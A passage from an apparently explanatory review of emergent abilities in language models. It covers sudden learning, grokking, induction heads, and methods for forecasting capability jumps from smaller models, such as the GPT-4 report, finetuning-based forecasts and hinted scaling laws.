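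Longer inputs made the patterns harder to find. On a second artificial task, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps when each state had 512 cells, unless the researchers steered their attention. This fits a mathematical result in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

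Sudden learning may be common even where the overall loss is smooth, as the quantization model supposes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model on three-digit addition and grouped the digits of the answers by when their loss fell. The groups matched the positions of the digits. They then split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved, which revealed another group, the cases that required carrying. The ordinary loss curves had not shown that the model learned to carry as a separate step.

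However, Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when improvement speeds up most. Even a slow curve has such a moment, so their method is better at finding which skills a model learns separately than at proving that it learns any of them abruptly.

### Gradual progress behind a flat score

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured a model's attention while its loss was nearly flat, not only before and after a sudden change. They trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, repeat the first one and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair. Its loss stayed almost flat for a long time and then fell suddenly.

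The share of attention on the right numbers rose much more gradually, from near 0 to nearly 0.8. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly changing. Multiplying this attention by ten shortened the flat stretch in the loss, and reducing it lengthened that stretch. So the slow improvement in attention helped cause the sudden improvement in the answers.

It is unclear whether attention in Pythia also improves gradually before a jump. Gopalani and Hu found other signs of the flat stretch early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, such as a tendency to repeat tokens, but they tracked how attention progressed only in small networks. Baherwani and colleagues saw attention patterns appear between two saved copies of a model, but the change might look gradual if someone measured it at every step.

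The mathematics is clearest for a puzzle called sparse parity, which *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used to study sudden learning. A network receives a long string of bits, each +1 or −1, and must give the product of a few of them without any indication of which ones matter. Partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. If three bits matter, a network that has found two of them but has the wrong third one still gets only half the answers right.

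Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this puzzle. Most did no better than guessing for a long time and then improved rapidly. Even before they improved, their weights were moving steadily away from their starting values, because each training step tended to change the weights on the hidden bits slightly more than the other weights.

To see how steady progress can produce a sudden result, take a simplified network that they analysed. It divides the input into three groups with one hidden bit in each, forms a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. If each step uses the exact average over all inputs, the weights on the irrelevant bits don't change, while the weight w on each hidden bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

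dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

where t is time, in units that make w infinite at t = 1. Suppose there are 101 bits in each group. The 100 irrelevant ones typically add up to about 10 in one direction or the other, so they drown out the hidden bit until its weight gets close to 10. The accuracies below are approximate.

| Time t | Weight on each hidden bit | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
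| 0.50 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

Halfway through, the weight on the hidden bits has doubled but accuracy has hardly changed. The weight grows at an increasing rate because the three weights reinforce each other, but it never jumps. Barak and colleagues proved that when the groups are large, a network of this kind has an error rate of at least 49% for nearly all the time before it succeeds.

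In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak compares this to the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues got by rescoring a model's answers. But in the parity puzzle the loss stays flat too, and the progress shows only in the weights. The network's behaviour really changes suddenly, as in the ontological reading, even though the cause builds up gradually.

The parity results also count against the lottery comparison, at least for this puzzle. If networks were searching at random, a few would solve the puzzle early by chance, but none did in a million runs. Widening the network also brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of attempts. The time a network took depended mostly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw.

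The chance differences between seeds may therefore come largely from the starting weights. A network whose initial weights happen to favour the right pattern would start closer to it, and the pattern would then develop steadily. Larger models could still have better odds, because more heads give them more chances of a good start. No one has tested whether this happens in Pythia.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network gets every training example right long before it can solve new ones, and then suddenly improves on those. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small transformer that added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7.

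The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right, but did badly on the rest until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network added by converting each number into rotations around a circle, combining the rotations and reading the answer from the result. It used five main frequencies of rotation.

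They used this knowledge to measure how far the method had developed at each point in training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much its loss on the training sums increased. They also measured the loss when they kept only those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the rotations. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its loss on both training and new sums hardly changed, but erasing the five frequencies did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on rotation instead of memory. The loss on new sums dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

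The method for adding therefore formed over thousands of passes, well before any test on new sums revealed it. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual, not sudden. But the last stage, when training removed the old mechanism, was more abrupt. The total size of the weights fell sharply, and the network's calculations rapidly became concentrated in a few frequencies.

Grokking in this strict sense needs a training set small enough to memorise. When Nanda and colleagues supplied more data, the delay between learning the training sums and learning the new ones disappeared, but the training and test losses both still fell sharply. Their measures of progress also depended on knowing the five frequencies, which they found by analysing the trained network, so someone watching the first run of a new kind of model would not know what to measure.

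### How far small models can stand in for frontier models

The experiments with the most seeds use the smallest models, because training a frontier model 200 times would be too expensive. Each of Zhao and colleagues' counting and addition runs took at most about six hours on a single GPU.

Some mechanisms carry over from small models to larger ones. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters tended to solve the same task in the same way, even when they used different attention heads. But the study used tasks that small models can do. Small models lack the disputed abilities, so they may have no mechanism to compare with the one in a large model.

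The evidence about induction heads is also weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models to test what the heads did, but not from their largest models, for which they had only 15 training checkpoints. They describe the evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

Baherwani and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only elementary skills, on Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters. Ten seeds per size leave a wide margin of error. If the chance of learning a skill were 80%, all ten runs would still succeed about 11% of the time. The success of all ten runs at 160 million parameters therefore does not prove that luck no longer matters at that size.

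Models with hundreds of billions of parameters almost certainly learn to copy a string of numbers whatever their random seed. If the same pattern holds for harder skills, the seed would matter most for abilities that a frontier model is only just large enough to learn. A developer whose model lacks a dangerous ability of this kind could not assume that a second model of the same size, trained from a different seed, would lack it too.

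## Whether the jumps can be predicted in advance

Whether someone can predict a jump depends on the data they have, the score they track and the theory they use to extrapolate it. Suppose two people are waiting for a kettle to boil. One watches for bubbles and has nothing to extrapolate. The other reads a thermometer, which shows 40°C and, a minute later, 50°C. If the second person knows that water boils at 100°C, they can predict that it will boil in about five minutes, even though the boiling starts just as abruptly for them as for the first person.

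Someone who has only GPT-3's six scores below 1% on three-digit addition has little basis for predicting the jump that follows. This unpredictability reflects the forecaster's limits, and a better method can remove it even if the jump stays just as sharp. An ability would be unpredictable in a stronger sense if nobody could work out when it would appear except by training the model, as in Bedau's weak emergence. Researchers can only find out whether language models have such abilities by trying to forecast them.

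### Straightening a curve in hindsight

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) seemed to offer a way to predict jumps in one score from a surrogate metric that changes smoothly. If token edit distance improves steadily, for example, a forecaster could extend its curve to larger models and then work out their exact-match scores.

Critics object that anyone can straighten a rising curve once they have seen all of it. Suppose four models score 1, 2, 4 and 90. If we replace each score with its rank, we get 1, 2, 3 and 4, which lie on a straight line. Before the fourth model existed, we could have used this line to predict that its score would rank highest, but not whether it would be 5 or 90. A smooth curve through past results is therefore no evidence that anyone could have predicted them, and only forecasts made beforehand count as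 evidence. The critics add that testers chose accuracy before they knew how it would change with scale, whereas "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used edit distance to explain jumps that others had already reported.

Defenders of the paper reply that partial credit is an ordinary idea that testers might have wanted even if nobody had heard of emergence. Changing the metric can remove a jump, but it can also create one from steady improvement. The defenders predict that most benchmarks will continue to show gradual progress if researchers keep using edit distance and the Brier score.

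This is a fair test of smoothness because it fixes the metrics in advance. But a forecaster also has to convert the smooth score into the score they want to predict.

Wei's test for a surrogate metric was whether forecasters could use the loss and accuracy of several small models to predict a large model's loss, and then convert that loss into an exact-match score. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His own group had found that loss improved while scores were still near chance, but had not been able to use this to predict the jumps.

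Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. The paper's derivation partly answers this, since it implies that scores should start to rise at a larger model size when a long answer has to be entirely right. But predicting that size requires first measuring how fast models improve on that task.

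### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished.

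The HumanEval forecast assumed that

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. This has the same form as the mirage view's formula, in which the logarithm of the success rate moves towards zero as a power of scale.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to the report, the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The report doesn't give figures for how far off the forecasts were.

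The forecast is weak evidence about emergence, because the method cannot handle a pass rate of zero. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts, which excludes problems that small models cannot do at all.

An accurate forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the average pass rate. A model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that solves one 1% of the time and the other always, but their average pass rates are 10% and 50.5%. Sorting the problems by difficulty reduces this problem.

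OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Measuring a success rate of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it tries 100 such problems once each, it has a 99% chance of scoring zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the model keep trying each problem until it has succeeded r times (usually one or two). Its score is r/K, where K is the number of attempts it needed.

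With r set to 1, this model needs 10,000 attempts on average. If testers stop after 100,000, as Hu and colleagues did, they have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing no success. But a single success gives only a rough estimate. There is an 80% chance that it comes between about the 1,050th and the 23,000th attempt, so the estimated rate could easily be nine times too high or less than half the true value. Waiting for 100 successes would reduce the typical error to about 10%, but it would take around a million attempts. Averaging over many problems also reduces the error.

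Such tiny rates are useful because they show a trend. Suppose a model four times as large solves the problem once in 100 attempts. Then −ln(success rate) halves, from 9.21 for the small model to 4.61 for the larger one. If it follows a power law, it will halve again each time model size quadruples.

| Relative size | −ln(success rate) | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
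| 4 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 16 | 2.30 | 10% | Forecast |
| 64 | 1.15 | 32% | Forecast |
| 256 | 0.58 | 56% | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to errors in the first measurement. If the testers had been unlucky and estimated the small model's rate at 1 in 1,000, they would have forecast 13% instead of 32% for a model 64 times its size.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each series on different data. For each problem, they fitted a curve to the results of the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the results of the largest.

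| Task | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first result, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value. The error was 19% on Emoji Movie, a task that involves naming a film from a string of emojis and that researchers often cite as an emergent ability. Even the largest model almost always failed at this task, so they had forecast a little more of the flat part of the curve and not the jump. The target model was also close in scale to the next largest model, with 1.6 times the parameters and about 2.6 times the compute.

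The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide such small improvements. It also left some abilities unexplained. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to follow strange patterns in the prompt. On five, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, which the power law does not allow. The other three were so hard that the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

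Hu and colleagues proved that a common explanation for jumps, that a task takes several steps, would bend the curve the other way, because the step that improves most slowly eventually limits overall improvement. They suggest instead that a model may have more than one internal method for the same task, and that a method that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly. Their formula for two methods fits the data well, but they fitted it after seeing the results. If they are right, small models' rare successes may come from a method that larger models no longer rely on, so those successes would poorly predict how larger models perform.

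*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) gives a more optimistic account. It extends the mirage view's argument to models that always write the most likely token, and describes emergence as a predictable effect of a smooth power law for individual tokens. This could explain the shape of a jump, but a forecaster would still need to measure the power law on the task in question.

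### Making the task easier for small models

Extra training can make an ability appear in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to forecast when larger models would have the ability without the extra training. They worked with partly trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model. These copies scored at or near chance on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (math problems), CommonsenseQA (common sense) and CoLA (grammar).

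Snell and colleagues gave the copies extra training on questions like those in each test. Scores then began to rise at a higher pre-training loss, which means in weaker models. The more practice questions they used, the earlier the rise began. They described the pattern with the formula

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which scores start to rise after training on D practice questions, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without extra training.

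The researchers checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which could already do the tasks. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They also measured how far ahead the method works by leaving out the best-trained small copies. It worked for models with up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

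An error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for Llama 2, another open family, on a difficult programming benchmark called APPS. All three Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would put the predicted size off by more than a factor of two. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the forecast against.

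The researchers don't know why the method works. The extra training might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability the model already had. The second explanation is plausible for MMLU, where practice questions help models learn to answer with a letter.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, changed the questions instead of the models. They gave models part of a worked solution, or a whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influenced each token that the tested model wrote. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as a larger model. They could therefore fit one S-shaped curve to model size and help together, then use it to forecast how a larger model would do with no help.

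Their main test used Delphi, a series of models trained on the same recipe with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. Models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved 0.5 to 2% of GSM8K problems without help. When shown half the words of each solution, all but the smallest models solved more than 7%.

Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and hints from a stronger model, the researchers forecast the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints missed by 13 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3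 points.

This is the best evidence so far that near-zero scores can support a long-range forecast. But the large models already existed, so the forecasts were not made in advance. All three versions of the method need a worked solution to every problem. Only the version that gave the 3-point error also needs a stronger model, so developers could not use that version to forecast an ability that no model has yet.

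Chance differences between training runs also affected the accuracy of the forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra models with different seeds and averaged their scores. When they used only the original run at each size, the average error in the Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

### Predicting one test from others

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used standard benchmark scores for 77 of other developers' published models, from 21 families. Three combined scores, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97% of the differences between models. Within a family, the combined score for general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

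Ruan and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on a new task from the combined scores. They fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The main tasks were four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than those based on compute alone. The researchers registered their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. These forecasts were also accurate.

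When model families jump at different parameter counts, averaging over them can hide the jumps. Comparing models by general ability instead of parameters also avoids this problem, as long as the families jump at the same level of ability. Ruan and colleagues found steep but smooth curves. They argue that such a curve looks like a break when researchers have only five models spread over a wide range of compute.

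However, some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance. On the arithmetic tasks, so many of these models were nearly perfect that the researchers had to remove the better ones to make the test meaningful. The method also needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so a forecaster would have to predict those scores first for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

The table compares the five methods.

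| Forecasters | Scores of the smaller models | Distance to the target | Error | Recorded in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Above zero on every problem used | 1,000 times the compute | No figure given | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Mostly very low | 1.6 times the parameters | 0.05% to 19% of the true rate | Not stated |
| Snell and colleagues | Near chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Under 0.1 in loss | No |
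| Ruan and colleagues | From chance to well above it | Up to Llama 3.1 405B | Lower than for forecasts from compute | For 20 models |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, on Delphi | 0.5 to 2% | 1,000 times the compute | 3 points | No |

A developer who wants warning of a dangerous ability needs a forecast that starts from models scoring near chance, extrapolates far beyond those models, and is recorded before the result is known. None of these forecasts meets all three conditions.

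### Why many forecasts fail

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict for a reason that the mirage paper did not consider. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which shares all three of that paper's authors, tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute.

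The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer followed compute closely. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Testers usually then divide the probability by the total for all the listed options, to ignore any other answers. After this step, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

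Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.40. It answers correctly if each of the three wrong options has 0.20, but not if one has 0.50 and the others have 0.05 each. To forecast the result, we would need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, as well as that of the right one. Errors in forecasting the wrong options don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift of probability between two of them matters only when one can overtake the right option.

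The Brier score did not solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. It is 0.48 in the first case above and 0.615 in the second, although the right option has the same probability in both. This weakens the mirage view's claim about predictability, because the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, yet a score that changes smoothly can still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question, but they found that these probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right option.

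Other kinds of irregularity are common too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' scores to their loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

The pattern for a given task also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The choice of text for measuring loss could also change which of two training datasets seemed better.

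Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if it fitted one simple kind of curve, so even a regular S-shape would not count. The tasks outside the 39% may therefore still be predictable by other methods, and the paper acknowledges that better techniques might overcome the difficulty. According to Berti and colleagues, a study by Ye and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

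Poorly tuned small models may account for some of the failures. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that small models are very sensitive to settings that developers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable scaling law, even for the loss, but with 256 they found an accurate one. They still warn that small errors compound when someone extends the curve to much larger models.

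Some recent results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that a simple law relates benchmark accuracy to training compute. However, van Adrichem and colleagues say this approach uses only models that already score above chance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. This low average doesn't show that the network can forecast emergent abilities, because it could still miss the few tasks where accuracy jumps. In July 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* still listed forecasting a threshold from small models and their internal variables as an open problem.

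### Surprise over time and surprise over scale

People who follow AI more often ask what models will be able to do next year than what a model with ten times the compute could do. Forecasts by date can fail too. For example, newer models exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's projections of hacking ability.

A miss of this kind doesn't show that any ability is emergent. A forecast of scores on a given date depends not only on how scale affects scores, but also on how much developers will spend, how much their methods will improve and when they will release their models. Suppose scores rise by exactly 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who knows this rule but expects compute to grow tenfold over two years will predict a gain of 10 points. If developers increase compute a hundredfold, scores will rise by 20 points, and the forecast will be wrong even though scores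 rose steadily with compute.

An ability that appears abruptly at a certain scale can still be predictable. If developers approach that scale at a steady pace, someone who knows the threshold can predict when the ability will appear. An index made from many benchmarks can rise smoothly while individual abilities jump, just as average loss can fall smoothly.

Post-training makes the two kinds of forecast harder to compare. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out that it can change a model's scores substantially while pre-training compute stays the same. Outsiders often have to forecast by date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release dates partly because developers do not reveal the compute used for their best models. A trend over dates combines all the causes of progress, so if the trend changes abruptly,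 we cannot tell whether scale was responsible.

### What a successful forecast says about the model

A jump can be sharp even when it is predicted in advance. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, showed this for small transformers that learn to copy repeated sequences with induction heads. Howe trained 30 of them with the same settings but different seeds, and the ability appeared abruptly in every run, between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

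An induction head relies on another attention head that looks at the previous token, and this other head formed first. Howe used its appearance as a warning sign, which typically came 975 steps before the ability did. The warning sign appeared across the runs in almost exactly the same order as the ability. Training loss predicted that order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

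Howe then tested the rule, without changing it, on 20 new runs, half with a wider network and half with a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them.

The alarm also gave false positives in another artificial language, where looking at the previous token is useful in its own right. It went off in all ten runs that Howe had designed so that induction could not develop. Adding a second condition, based on the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms. But to design such a rule, a forecaster has to know which mechanism comes first, and nobody knows this for most abilities. The forecasts also cover only when a model learns something during training, not how large a model must be to learn it.

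How a forecast works matters more than whether it succeeds for judging whether the model really changed. If someone extends a smooth trend in per-token success and correctly predicts a jump in exact match, the metric is enough to explain the jump, which supports the mirage view for that ability. If the forecast depends on a new mechanism forming inside the model, its success supports the view that the model really changed. The formulas from Snell and colleagues and from van Adrichem and colleagues both allow a flat stretch followed by a rise, but they don't specify what happens inside the model at the turning point, so either view could explain why they work.

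A failed forecast is even harder to interpret, because the model may have changed in a way that wasn't visible in smaller models, or the forecaster may have used too few test questions, badly tuned models or the wrong curve. If it is random which training runs produce a skill, even a perfect theory of scale could give only the probability that the next run will produce it.

This is a problem for the 2022 definition, which requires emergent abilities to be unpredictable. Unscrambling words counted as emergent in 2022, but two years later Ruan and colleagues forecast stronger models' scores on that task from those of weaker models. If "unpredictable" means that no available method works, the ability stopped being emergent when they published their method, even though the models Wei and colleagues had tested had not changed. Unpredictability in this sense depends on which forecasting methods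 are available, whether or not the jumps are sharp.
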